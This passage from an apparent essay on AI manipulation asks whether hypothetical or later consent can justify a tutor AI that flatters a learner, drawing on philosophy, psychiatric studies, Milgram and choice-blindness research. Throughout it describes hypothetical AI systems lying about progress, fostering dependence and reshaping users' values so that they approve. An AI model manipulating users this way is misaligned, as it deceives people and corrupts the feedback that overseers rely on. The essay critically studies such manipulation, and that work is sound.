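If the developer of Nadia's tutor claims that she would have accepted the flattery had she not made some mistake in her thinking, it should be able to name the mistake and give evidence of it other than her refusal.

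### Idealised reflection

In the most ambitious version, the imagined person thinks for much longer and also becomes better at thinking. A detailed example of this idealised reflection is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for an extremely powerful AI, not as a test for manipulation. It is what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

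Each of these changes corrects something different. Knowing more would correct Fred's mistake about the diamond. Thinking faster would help someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would see a much simpler way if he had another week to think. Becoming more the person one wishes to be deals with conflicts between desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. With less of it he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing among the things Fred wants on reflection. The last change takes into account that people grow up among other people, which a forecast of what Fred would think alone in a padded cell would leave out.

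Yudkowsky also offers some rough measures of how far to trust such a forecast. *Spread* is how unpredictable the person's wishes become. *Muddle* is how inconsistent they are, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree that he wants box B, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible.

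Yudkowsky thinks that as distance and spread grow, a forecast weakens much faster as a reason to act than as a reason not to. If our remote future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, we needn't fill our lives with it, but we should probably stop anyone from destroying it all. By the same reasoning, the developer has a good reason to stop if Nadia would reject the flattery after long reflection, but very little reason to go ahead if she would accept it only for reasons she can't follow today.

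### An idealised copy as the baseline

In a review of attempts to define manipulation, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers a definition based on what a person would eventually conclude alone, given infinite time and good conditions for reflection. On this view, an AI counsels the person when it pushes them towards those conclusions and manipulates them when it pushes them away.

An alternative baseline, the values people would have had if the AI had done nothing, can make even true information look like manipulation. For example, a man might stop wanting to eat octopus after an AI tells him how intelligent octopuses are. Under Byrnes's baseline, the conversation counts as counsel if the man's idealised copy would also know this and stop wanting to eat octopus.

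As stated, however, the rule depends only on the direction in which the AI moves someone. Suppose Nadia's idealised copy would think Portuguese well worth learning. Under the rule, a tutor that lies about her progress to keep her interested is counselling her, because it moves her towards that conclusion, while a tutor that puts her off by honestly telling her how long fluency takes is manipulating her. Most people would say the opposite. We could repair the rule by also asking what the copy thinks of the lie, but then we need to know whether Nadia would have consented to the lie, which is the question we started with.

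Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he says he has no idea what reward function or training environment would produce such an abstract motivation. He is concerned with future AIs that learn and form motives somewhat as brains do. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can observe Nadia's idealised copy, so the developer would have to score the AI using a stand-in, such as ratings from ordinary people or another model's forecast of what the copy would think. The AI would then learn to do whatever earns a good score, including things the copy would reject.

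### Whether a hypothetical agreement counts

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If I take your car without asking, you can complain even if you would have lent it to me. Clarke objects to panels for a similar reason. Autonomy usually means being the author of your own actions, so nobody else's decision can be your informed consent, however well they know your preferences. He adds that a person may see that an experiment would do far more good than harm and still choose not to take part.

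Defenders of hypothetical consent can accept all this and say that such consent authorises nothing, and is only evidence of how to respect someone's values when nobody can ask them. A surgeon with an unconscious patient has to do something, and going by what the patient would have wanted is better than going by what the surgeon would want.

This is a good reply for the surgeon, but not for Nadia's developer, who could ask her but would rather not because asking would spoil the tactic. Even if Nadia would have said yes, the developer made a decision that was hers to make. So hypothetical consent is a much stronger defence when asking is impossible than when it would only spoil the influence.

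Clarke proposes a way to get actual consent without revealing the deception to the participant. Suppose researchers tell my Aunt Mabel, a trusted relative who knows me well, about the deception. She advises me whether to take part, and I decide based on her advice. Clarke calls this indirect consent and compares it to eating a new food because a reliable regulator has approved it. Nadia could similarly let her sister inspect the tutor's hidden tactics. Not everyone has a relative who can do this, and an ethics committee in her place would not know each person as well. But indirect consent still leaves the decision with Nadia, who can turn the tutor down.

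### Reflection with many endpoints

Idealised reflection may not lead to a single answer. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises this problem for the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. A person's values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits of thought, so we can't hold the values fixed while adding knowledge and intelligence, and the result depends partly on how the reflection is done.

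Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or logical errors, would turn her into an egoist. If her idealised reflection includes reading it, she ends up an egoist, and if not, she may remain an altruist. The novel might brainwash her or show her a more compelling way to live. To decide whether her reflection should include it, we need to know which influences are legitimate, which is what we wanted to learn from the reflection.

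An informed person's answer can also depend on the order in which she learns the facts. If Nadia first hears that flattered beginners are twice as likely to finish the course, she may decide the praise is harmless and later dismiss a story about a man who overestimated his Portuguese and embarrassed himself in Lisbon. If she hears the story first, she may resolve never to trust flattery again and be unmoved by the statistic.

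Yudkowsky anticipates some of this. His proposal relies on extrapolation where it "converges rather than diverges". Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI should leave options open, and if the results are too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. A reviewer can apply this rule by estimating Nadia's answer along several reasonable paths and reaching a verdict only if the estimates agree. Someone still has to decide which paths are reasonable, so the circularity remains. It matters least when the extrapolation is short, since Fred will want box B whatever order he learns things in.

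Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying forever to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves, often in the present. If he is right, there may be no fact about what Nadia would ultimately want from her tutor until she has made up her mind, which is another reason to ask her where possible.

### Who makes the estimate

An absent person can't correct an estimate of her wishes, and the people making it often want a particular answer. The tutor's developer could describe the tactic to the panel as "building early confidence" and leave out the mistakes it hides. It could recruit devoted users whom the tutor has already flattered. It could also decide that the thirty people who refused can't have understood the question, which is much like the inference Sugden criticises in *Nudge*. Clarke finds a similar bias among social scientists,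 who defend deception by emphasising the value of their research and playing down its harms; one wrote that the main danger to the typical subject was boredom.

Yudkowsky himself warns against extrapolating a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He thinks people are too unreliable at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks his friends should accept his answer. He thinks different precautions apply to an AI built to extrapolate people's wishes. But an AI rewarded for keeping learners subscribed would have much the same bias as the company, because it would get more reward by estimating that Nadia agrees.

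Some safeguards are simple. Someone with no stake in the answer can write the description and choose the panel, and the developer can commit to a threshold before seeing any results. An actual refusal should always override an estimate.

The developer can also check its estimates. It could pick 200 new learners at random, record a prediction for each, then ask them, and give them all an honest tutor whatever they answer. If it predicted 180 acceptances and only 140 accept, its estimates are biased towards the answer the developer wants. It should compare individual answers as well as totals, because the predicted total can be right even if the predictions are wrong for nearly everyone who refuses. This check is possible only when the imagined person differs from the real one by a few facts. Nobody can interview a copy of Nadia who has had unlimited time to think, so a bias in that estimate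 could easily go unnoticed.

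## Asking for approval after the influence

After Nadia's Portuguese tutor has given her two weeks of inflated praise, its developer can tell her what the tutor did and ask whether she approves. The developer doesn't have to guess what she would have said, she knows what the tactic was like, and telling her can no longer spoil it. But her answer comes too late to prevent the influence, and it isn't clear what her approval can achieve at that point.

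Philosophers have mostly argued about this in connection with paternalism, which means interfering with people's freedom for their own good. Paternalism isn't always manipulative. Someone who drags you out of the road, for example, isn't playing on your feelings. But it raises the same question of whether your approval afterwards can justify what someone did without your agreement.

### The parent's wager and Carter's condition

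In the early 1970s, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later see the sense in them. He called this later approval "future-oriented consent". For adults, he used a form of hypothetical consent, asking which restrictions fully rational people would accept in advance as insurance against their own weaknesses.

Dworkin returns to later approval when he discusses a man who knows the risks of driving but still finds seat belts too much trouble. He suggests that after a bad accident the man would admit the inconvenience wasn't so terrible, and he probably would. But a driver with the same habits who never crashed would have no reason to admit this, so a later judgment can depend as much on luck as on the merits of seat belts.

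Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea to adults and made actual consent the foundation of a condition that she considered both necessary and sufficient for justified paternalism. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, a critical reply, sets out its central clauses. At least one of the following must be true:

- Before the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
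- After the interference, the person explicitly consents to it.
- After the interference, the person is disposed to consent, either on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information.

The last clause covers people who haven't said yes. Suppose a learner is annoyed that the tutor left her mistakes uncorrected, but would stop objecting if she heard that beginners who get every correction tend to quit. She already satisfies Carter's clause. This is hypothetical consent again, but it concerns the learner as she is now, and the developer can check it by giving her the information. The developer should have to do this, because otherwise it could answer every complaint by claiming that the learner would stop objecting if she knew more.

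Carter had added exceptions in her 1974 master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism*. Consent was not sufficient if someone obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences, or if it was due to missing information or a logical error.

### Being glad and consenting

In a 1986 book, Van De Veer imagined hoodlums who knock out a traveller, making him miss his plane. The plane explodes and kills everyone on board. The traveller is grateful to have missed it, but his gratitude hardly makes the assault acceptable.

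Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, agrees about the hoodlums but denies that the case counts against later consent. The traveller is glad, all things considered, that the gang stopped him, but he can still think they wronged him and demand compensation. If he does, he hasn't consented. In Chwang's milder example, a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be relieved to be rid of the scorpion and still want him to pay for the bag.

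People also consent to things they don't want. You might agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing you were going to yours. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang had no desire to be cited, but he told the student he didn't mind.

On his account, not minding is the attitude that matters in consent, whether it comes before or after the act. It takes more than having no attitude, because a person who doesn't mind has considered the act and gives up any claim to compensation for it.

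In *Paternalism and Consent*, Husak also distinguishes welcoming something from consenting to it, but he doubts that anyone can consent retrospectively. He imagines that his wife leaves him for another man and breaks his heart. Later he marries someone he loves more and decides that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of their property depends on whether he consented to the separation, she can't argue that he has now consented.

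If Nadia says she is glad she learned Portuguese, we still don't know whether she minds the flattery. She has consented in Chwang's sense if she would have preferred honesty but doesn't object to the flattery, and she hasn't if she wants her money back, even if she loves her new Portuguese.

### Whether consent can come afterwards

It may be a mistake to talk of consenting to something that has already happened. Peter Gardner, writing about education, observed that consent, like permission, concerns the present or the future. Van De Veer made the point in terms of rights. If Nadia has a right to honest feedback, she keeps it until she gives it up. She still had that right when the tutor flattered her in March, and it seems that nothing she says in June can change that. Chwang quotes Van De Veer calling such a retroactive effect "surpassingly mysterious".

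Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about not minding a past event. He also compares later consent to repaying a loan. A borrower can get money today because they will repay it later, and nobody thinks this requires causes to run backwards.

This shows that later consent makes sense, but not that it can do everything prior consent does. The borrower and the bank agree on terms before any money changes hands, whereas Nadia and her tutor agreed on nothing. Chwang tentatively suggests that the attitude he has in mind could be called forgiveness, and people usually forgive only what they think was wrong. If Nadia drops her complaint in June, that may settle things between her and the company, but it doesn't follow that the tutor treated her properly in March, let alone that the tutor never manipulated her.

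### If lightning strikes first

Van De Veer also objected that the person might be killed by lightning or a car before consenting, and then the morality of the interference would depend on a later accident. Husak makes the same objection with the example of Billy, a four-year-old whose father withholds ice cream until he eats his vegetables. His father was right to do this even if a bus kills Billy before he is old enough to have an opinion about it.

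Chwang answers that we can judge an act by its actual outcome or by what the person acting could reasonably expect, as long as we treat prior and later consent alike. If we judge by outcome, relying on prior consent can also go wrong by chance. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but others trick the surgeon into believing she agreed, so the surgeon has the bad luck of operating without consent. If we judge by reasonable expectations, we excuse the surgeon, but we must also excuse someone who had good reason to expect later consent before the lightning prevented it.

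I think this answers the objection, though at a price.

In the version based on expectations, Chwang accepts that, strictly speaking, the justified expectation of consent justifies the act, and the consent itself does not. Sometimes that expectation is very safe. In John Stuart Mill's example, someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Almost anyone you pulled back would be fine with it once you explained. Chwang concedes that in many other cases the expectation may not be strong enough.

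Husak also thinks that even a perfect forecast would be irrelevant. Billy might grow up stubborn or stupid and resent the vegetables all his life, and his father would still have been right. Husak would rather ask whether the interference was reasonable, which is easiest to show when a parent imposes something minor and clearly useful on a child who can't yet decide well. That reasoning fits Billy better than Nadia, an adult who can judge for herself how much flattery she wants.

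Expecting someone to consent later is also a poor excuse for overriding their refusal now. Chwang discusses Don Juan, who ignores women's refusals because he has good reason to believe they will change their minds afterwards. Chwang grants, somewhat reluctantly, that this is still rape. He explains that in sexual matters a refusal tends to outweigh consent given at another time, even the day before. He treats sex as a special case, but influence on someone's mind can be intimate too. If a learner has asked her tutor to be honest, the tutor should be honest, however likely she is to laugh about the flattery later.

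Forecasts can also be wrong. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who condemns his rescuers for stopping him on the unsafe bridge. The rescue was still justified if nobody knew he would object, but stopping him again would be wrong. By the same reasoning, if Nadia complains, the flattery should at least stop for her.

Critics also object that a brainwasher could produce the consent he needs. Chwang replies that some ways of causing consent are illegitimate, whether the consent comes before or after the act.

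### Patients admitted against their will

Psychiatry offers a large test of such forecasts, because doctors often detain patients believing that the patients will later approve. The psychiatrist Alan Stone used this expected gratitude to justify involuntary commitment in his "thank you" theory. The review *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes the belief as widespread among care providers. It cites an earlier review by Katsakou and colleagues, which found that between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their involuntary admission as justified or the treatment as beneficial.

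McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, analysed data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. At three months, researchers asked them to rate their admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"). Of the 1,353 patients interviewed, 847 (62.6%) answered above 5, which counted as approval. The remaining 37.4% included people who chose the neutral 5.

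Most patients who answered approved, which gives the theory some support. But a doctor who counted on their later approval would have been wrong about more than a third of them, so approval was much less certain than in Mill's bridge example. Approval was lower among patients whom staff had forced to take medication (57.7%) than among the others (64.6%). The association remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for factors including diagnosis, symptoms and country. They found no such association for seclusion, but staff had secluded only 84 patients, so the study could easily have missed one.

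A patient can think her hospital admission was right without being grateful for it. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, a study at two South African hospitals, found that two thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only just over a third were pleased about it. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) similarly found that many participants later acknowledged that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, yet viewed inpatient treatment negatively overall.

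Patients who take their treatment without complaint may still not want it. One patient in *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* believed that refusing treatment could lead to months on a locked ward and a forced injection, and said, "now I swallow the tablet and bite me tongue". A nurse who only saw the patient take the tablet might mistake this for consent.

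### Milgram's survey

In a questionnaire, Milgram asked the people he had deceived in his electric-shock experiments how they felt about having taken part. According to Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, 43% were very glad, 40% were glad, and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. People who had obeyed the experimenter answered much like those who hadn't. Discover dates the survey to a few weeks after the experiment, but the Open University dates it to a year after.

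These figures look far better than the 62.6% approval in the European psychiatric study, but Milgram's participants had already heard his account of the experiment. According to Discover, the researchers told them the truth straight after the experiment and assured the obedient ones that their behaviour was normal, although archival research has since raised doubts about these debriefings. Milgram then mailed 800 participants his questionnaire and a report explaining why the deception had been necessary, according to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*.

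*Happy to have been of service* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2015) examines the replies in Yale's Milgram archive. Haslam and colleagues argue that participants were happy because the experimenter had convinced them that they were contributing to a progressive enterprise. In their view, the main ethical problem was the ideology that Milgram's team used to relieve the stress of the experiments and to justify harming others, more than the stress itself. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, made a related criticism in 2017, describing the replies as after-the-fact justifications coloured by the debriefing.

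We can't tell how much the report changed people's answers, because Milgram sent it with the questionnaire. Without the report, anyone who still believed the shocks were real could not have judged the deception, so participants had to rely on an explanation from the man who had deceived them. Milgram also asked whether they were glad to have taken part, and a man could be glad to have helped science and still mind that Milgram lied to him.

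### When to ask, and who should ask

Nadia's answer may depend on when the developer asks her. On the day the flattery ends, she may not know yet whether it did her any good, and two years later she may have forgotten how misled she felt. Gardner warned that nostalgia removes the unpleasant parts of the past. Nadia will also probably judge the tutor more kindly in a week when she passes an exam than in a week when she fails one.

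Asking her a month after the flattery ends, and again after a year, would show whether her view is stable. The developer should set both dates beforehand, so it can't stop asking as soon as it gets an answer it likes.

It matters who asks, particularly when the person has something to fear from answering honestly. When the European researchers interviewed their patients, 152 were still in hospital. In a more extreme case, William Eilers's relatives hired people to abduct him and talk him out of a cult. His captors held him for five and a half days, and he pretended to consent after several days, according to Open Casebook's *The Falsely Consenting Cultist*.

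Nadia is in no such danger, but she might soften her answer if a tutor she likes asks the question. Someone with no stake in the result should ask her instead, and should also explain the tactic to her. The explanation should include both the developer's reasons for the flattery and the case against it. Milgram's participants did not hear both sides.

### What to ask about

*Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* describes a study by Sibitz and colleagues in which former psychiatric patients saw involuntary care as a necessary emergency brake, an unnecessary overreaction, or a practice in need of improvement. A yes-or-no question would not capture the last view well. A person may accept that someone had to step in but object to how they did it, so Nadia's developer would learn more by asking several questions.

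| Question for Nadia | What her answer is about |
|---|---|
| Are you glad you took the course? | Gratitude for the result |
| Did you need that much praise to keep going? | Whether the tactic was necessary |
| Do you mind that the tutor left half your mistakes uncorrected? | Consent in Chwang's sense |
| Does the company owe you anything for it? | Whether she gives up her claim |
| May the tutor do this again if you take up Spanish? | Prior consent for next time |

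Asking Nadia what the company owes her is better than offering her a refund, because many people who don't mind would still take the money. She should also be able to answer "I don't mind" and "I don't know" separately, since a patient who chose 5 on the European scale could have meant either.

### People who don't reply

A third of the patients in the European study never said whether they approved. Depending on how those 677 patients would have answered, the approval rate could have been anywhere from 42% to 75%. This range covers only people who joined the study. About half the patients at each centre were eligible, and about 48% of those agreed to take part.

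A company that surveys its users by email may hear back from only a small share of them. Suppose it writes to 1,000 learners, 300 reply, and 240 of those say they don't mind the flattery. The company could advertise that 80% don't mind, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on the 700 who didn't reply. Learners who felt cheated may have cancelled and stopped opening the company's emails.

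To narrow the range, the developer could pick 70 of the 700 silent learners at random and have an independent interviewer keep calling until they answer. If 28 of the 70 don't mind, the best estimate for the silent group is 40%, or 280 people. Adding the 240 who said in their replies that they don't mind gives 520 out of 1,000, so the estimated approval rate falls from 80% to about 52%.

An individual learner's silence doesn't show whether she minds. Carter's clause would count her as consenting if she would have said yes when asked, but a developer that can't reach her can only guess what she would have said. The developer should record her answer as unknown and leave the flattery off if she returns to the course.

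## How an influence can produce approval of itself

Suppose an independent interviewer fairly explains the Portuguese tutor's flattery to Nadia and asks whether she minds. She sincerely says she doesn't. The flattery could still have produced that answer. Two weeks of inflated praise may have convinced her that she has a rare gift for languages and that her tutor recognised it, which would leave her little reason to mind.

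Alice's contentment with her assistant raised the same objection, which goes as follows:

1. People judge an influence using the values, beliefs and standards they have at the time, and their attachments affect the judgment too.
2. Some manipulative influences change these things in ways that make people approve of the influence.
3. Someone changed in this way can approve sincerely, even after careful thought, because she does her thinking with the values and beliefs that the influence left her.
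4. If an influence does this well enough, the people it manipulated approve about as often as people whom nobody manipulated, so approval can't tell the two groups apart.
5. Therefore, unless we know that an influence did not work in this way, sincere approval of it doesn't show that nobody manipulated the person, and neither does reflective endorsement.

Even if the conclusion is true, Nadia may be right about her tutor, and her approval may be worth something. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is a claim about what influences do and could be true in several ways.

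### Five ways to produce approval

An influence can change a person's values, as when Alice, who used to care a great deal about her health, comes to care less. *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, a short essay on controlling AI, considers an AI that is tasked with satisfying human preferences and can also change them. We should expect it to replace them with preferences that are easy to satisfy. The essay calls a person remade in this way an "engineered fanatic". Careful reflection won't help such a person, because weighing the assistant's conduct more carefully against her new values will only make Alice approve of it more.

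An influence can also change a person's beliefs about what happened. If Nadia wrongly thinks she earned all the praise, her approval of the course is based on a false belief about it. This is the easiest problem to fix, since someone can tell her the facts, but she has to believe that person. If the tutor has spent months hinting that human teachers feel threatened by it, she may not believe a teacher who says it flattered her.

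A person's standards can shift while their values and their knowledge of the facts stay the same. Omar, who let a chatbot try to change his mind about nuclear power, cares about honest argument before and after. Over several weeks, the chatbot gets him used to the idea that an honest argument is one with a calm tone and a lot of figures. When he rereads the transcripts to check whether it treated him fairly, he finds both and concludes that it did, knowing exactly what it said to him.

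Dependence on an AI can also lead someone to approve of its influence. A lonely man whose companion chatbot gradually replaced his friends may ask the chatbot whether it has been good for him. He may also approve of it because he can't bear the thought of losing it. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes an extreme version, the "yes-man", who agrees to anything the AI suggests. The essay suggests detecting manipulation by checking whether small changes in the AI's goal would lead it to give people different values. An AI that makes fanatics would fail this check, because each version of its goal calls for a different fanatic, but an AI that makes yes-men could pass, because they suit almost any goal.

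Finally, people want their past choices to make sense. Nadia has paid for a year's subscription, recommended the tutor to her friends and turned down a place in an evening class. If the tutor misled her, she chose badly and gave bad advice, so she has a reason to believe that it didn't. The tutor could have created this reason just by getting her to commit. The same wish affects people nobody has manipulated, such as someone who bought an expensive, unreliable car and insists it was a good choice.

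### Why sincerity is no defence

The man who pretended to give in to the people trying to talk him out of a cult was insincere, and a private interview in a safe place would probably have revealed it. Such an interview can't reveal manufactured endorsement, because the person is saying what she really thinks. The objection is to how she came to think it. Othello sincerely believes that Desdemona is guilty, but his sincerity isn't evidence that Iago was honest with him.

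Sincere approval may also last longer than pretended approval. Someone who is pretending can stop once she is safe, but someone who sincerely approves will probably defend her view, and defending it may strengthen it. Psychologists have studied something close to this by getting people to defend choices they never made.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

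Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time to choose and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps they reported in interviews afterwards, the overall total was at most 26%. They explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and feeling as choices they had. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected, such as a hair colour that the woman they chose didn't have. Others gave reasons that only fitted their original choice, so some trace of it had survived. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness".

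According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that the later interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the trick and were too polite to mention it. The effect also extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen, and the tasters detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

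Politics is a harder test, because few people care much which of two strangers is prettier. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people at a Swedish university to mark how far they agreed with twelve policy statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. An app then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint, so that a supporter of a policy appeared to oppose it. Half the participants only read their answers aloud, and the other half also explained them. Everyone could press a button to change an answer. A second experiment repeated this with 232 people.

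Participants corrected 134 of 277 false answers in the first experiment and 234 of 464 in the second, about half each time. They were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident about it. In the second experiment, people who scored well on a short reasoning test also corrected more, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table shows how often the new rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original.

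| Answer | Experiment 1, same day | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, same day | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, left to stand | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| False, corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row overstates the effect of the false answers, because the people who let them stand were already less sure of their views. A fairer comparison is between all the altered answers and all the unaltered ones, because the app chose at random which to alter. On that comparison, a false answer moved people's views that same day by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. A week later, the shifts were about 5 and 7 points. These changes are modest, but the people had spent only a few minutes with a tablet.

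Arguing for a false answer seemed to reinforce it. Among people who did not correct a false answer, those who had also explained it moved about 10 points further toward it on the same day. This finding is uncertain because people who had to explain their answers also corrected somewhat more of them, so those who made no correction may have differed between the two groups in other ways. The effect of explaining was also not statistically significant across all altered answers.

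The participants in these experiments were defending a choice they didn't know anyone had interfered with, rather than approving of an influence, so the experiments support only part of the second and third premises. They show that a person can give fluent, sincere reasons for a position that someone else has just given her, and can still partly hold it a week later. A reviewer who hears Nadia explain at length why the flattery was right for her can't assume that those reasons led her to approve, because she may have come up with them when the reviewer asked.

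### The same experiment with AI answers

Companies often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on such ratings. Fifty people recruited online each compared twenty pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them it was their choice, and asked them to justify it. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

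Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. But 40% of participants showed some sign of having noticed, including nine who let every swap pass and then described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a company collecting ratings, because the wrong rating enters its data either way. But some participants may have been insincere, justifying an answer they knew they hadn't chosen. Language models also classified which justifications were objections, and they classified a complaint about the quality of the displayed answer as a failure to notice. The true rate of blindness is therefore probably lower than 91%, though it may still be high.

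Replacing people with models does not obviously solve the problem. Wu also had fifteen language models choose between answers, then calmly and falsely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of the fifteen almost never accepted this, and the rest accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Unlike the human participants, the models could reread their earlier choice. When Wu had the models state only a choice, with no reasons to look back at, one model, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false reports to 52%. The models yielded much more often under pressure. When the experimenter correctly recalled a model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider, the median model switched 91% of the time. Newer, more capable models may be steadier.

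*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who rate AI answers often make up a preference on the spot from cues in the question, especially when the question concerns values. In two sets of ratings, removing the people whose answers were most inconsistent reversed the majority's judgment about harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. Nadia may likewise have had no view about flattery until the interviewer asked her. If so, the way he asked may have shaped her answer as much as the tutor did.

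### How much approval is worth

The fourth premise depends on how often manipulated people approve of their treatment compared with everyone else. Suppose an AI assistant has manipulated 200 of its 1,000 users, so before we ask whether a given user approves, the chance that it manipulated them is 20%. Suppose also that 80% of the other 800 users approve of how it has treated them. The table compares the case where 40% of the manipulated users approve with the case where 95% do.

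| | 40% of manipulated users approve | 95% of manipulated users approve |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated users who approve | 80 | 190 |
| Other users who approve | 640 | 640 |
| Chance that the assistant manipulated a user who approves | 80/720 = 11% | 190/830 = 23% |
| Manipulated users who don't approve | 120 | 10 |
| Other users who don't approve | 160 | 160 |
| Chance that it manipulated a user who doesn't approve | 120/280 = 43% | 10/170 = 6% |

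Approval lowers the chance of manipulation from 20% to about 11% with the first assistant, but raises it to about 23% with the second. We calculate this by multiplying the original odds of manipulation, 1 to 4, by the approval rate among manipulated users divided by the rate among the others. Multiplying by 0.40/0.80 gives 1 to 8 for the first assistant, and multiplying by 0.95/0.80 gives about 1.2 to 4 for the second. If both groups approve at the same rate, the odds don't change, so approval isn't evidence either way.

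A rise from 20% to 23% is small, so we shouldn't suspect that users were manipulated just because they approve of the second assistant. Their approval is nearly useless as evidence either way. More strangely, the last row implies that the second assistant probably didn't manipulate a user who doesn't approve of it. That would be a bad reason to dismiss a complaint, because complaints usually contain details, such as what the assistant said and when, that a reviewer can check against the logs.

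The approval rate among manipulated users is also the hardest of these numbers to measure, because a reviewer would first have to identify those users without relying on their approval. The rate can also rise if the developer trains the assistant on user ratings, since this rewards whatever raises approval, including among people the assistant manipulates. An assistant that went from the first column to the second would still be manipulating 200 people, but the company would see overall approval rise from 72% to 83%.

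### Whether it matters where an approval came from

In these calculations, approval is evidence about whether anyone misused the person's judgment. But one might think a person's wholehearted approval settles the matter by itself.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own when she wholeheartedly endorses having it, whatever its origin. Philosophers call this a structural account because it depends only on how a person's attitudes fit together now. Final Alice wants the burger, is glad to be someone who wants burgers, and has no wish to be otherwise. On a structural account, her taste for burgers is as much her own as anyone else's is theirs.

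A structural account has much in its favor. Nobody chooses their parents or first language, and if an unchosen origin disqualified a value, hardly anyone would have values of their own. The account also protects people from experts who want to dismiss their considered views as conditioning.

Alfred Mele and John Christman hold historical accounts, on which it also matters how someone acquired her values. Mele compares two people with identical values, one who developed them over many years and one who was brainwashed into them overnight. On a purely structural account there is no difference between them, but most people think there is one.

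Historical accounts then need a criterion for which histories are bad. One option, close to Christman's, is to ask whether the person would reject the way she acquired a value if she examined that process. Final Alice might examine the soothing and feel grateful for it, so this option must also require that the influence hasn't distorted her reflection. Another option is to require that she acquired the value through her own reasoning. That rules out the overnight brainwashers but helps less with chatbots, for the same reasons that "bypassing reason" works poorly as a definition of manipulation.

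The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming all or most of someone's mind, by methods such as neurological engineering or radical indoctrination. It calls this global manipulation and contrasts it with ordinary tactics such as guilt trips. Few philosophers have explored how the two are related. A chatbot's influence on a man it talks to every evening for a year falls somewhere between them, so even a firm intuition about overnight brainwashing may be of little help in judging his case.

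The dispute is also more about autonomy than manipulation. Suppose a man's friend gets him to go to a party by lying about who will be there, and he meets his future wife. He loves her wholeheartedly, and his love is his own, but his friend still lied to him. Similarly, even if Frankfurt is right that final Alice's contentment is fully hers, which would be a reason to respect it, her assistant could still have manipulated her into it.

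### Wanting what is available

Approval can also adapt to circumstances without any manipulator. Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and sincerely decides that they are sour. Elster distinguishes the fox's change of preference, which happens without his noticing, from deliberately training yourself to want what you can have, as a Stoic might.

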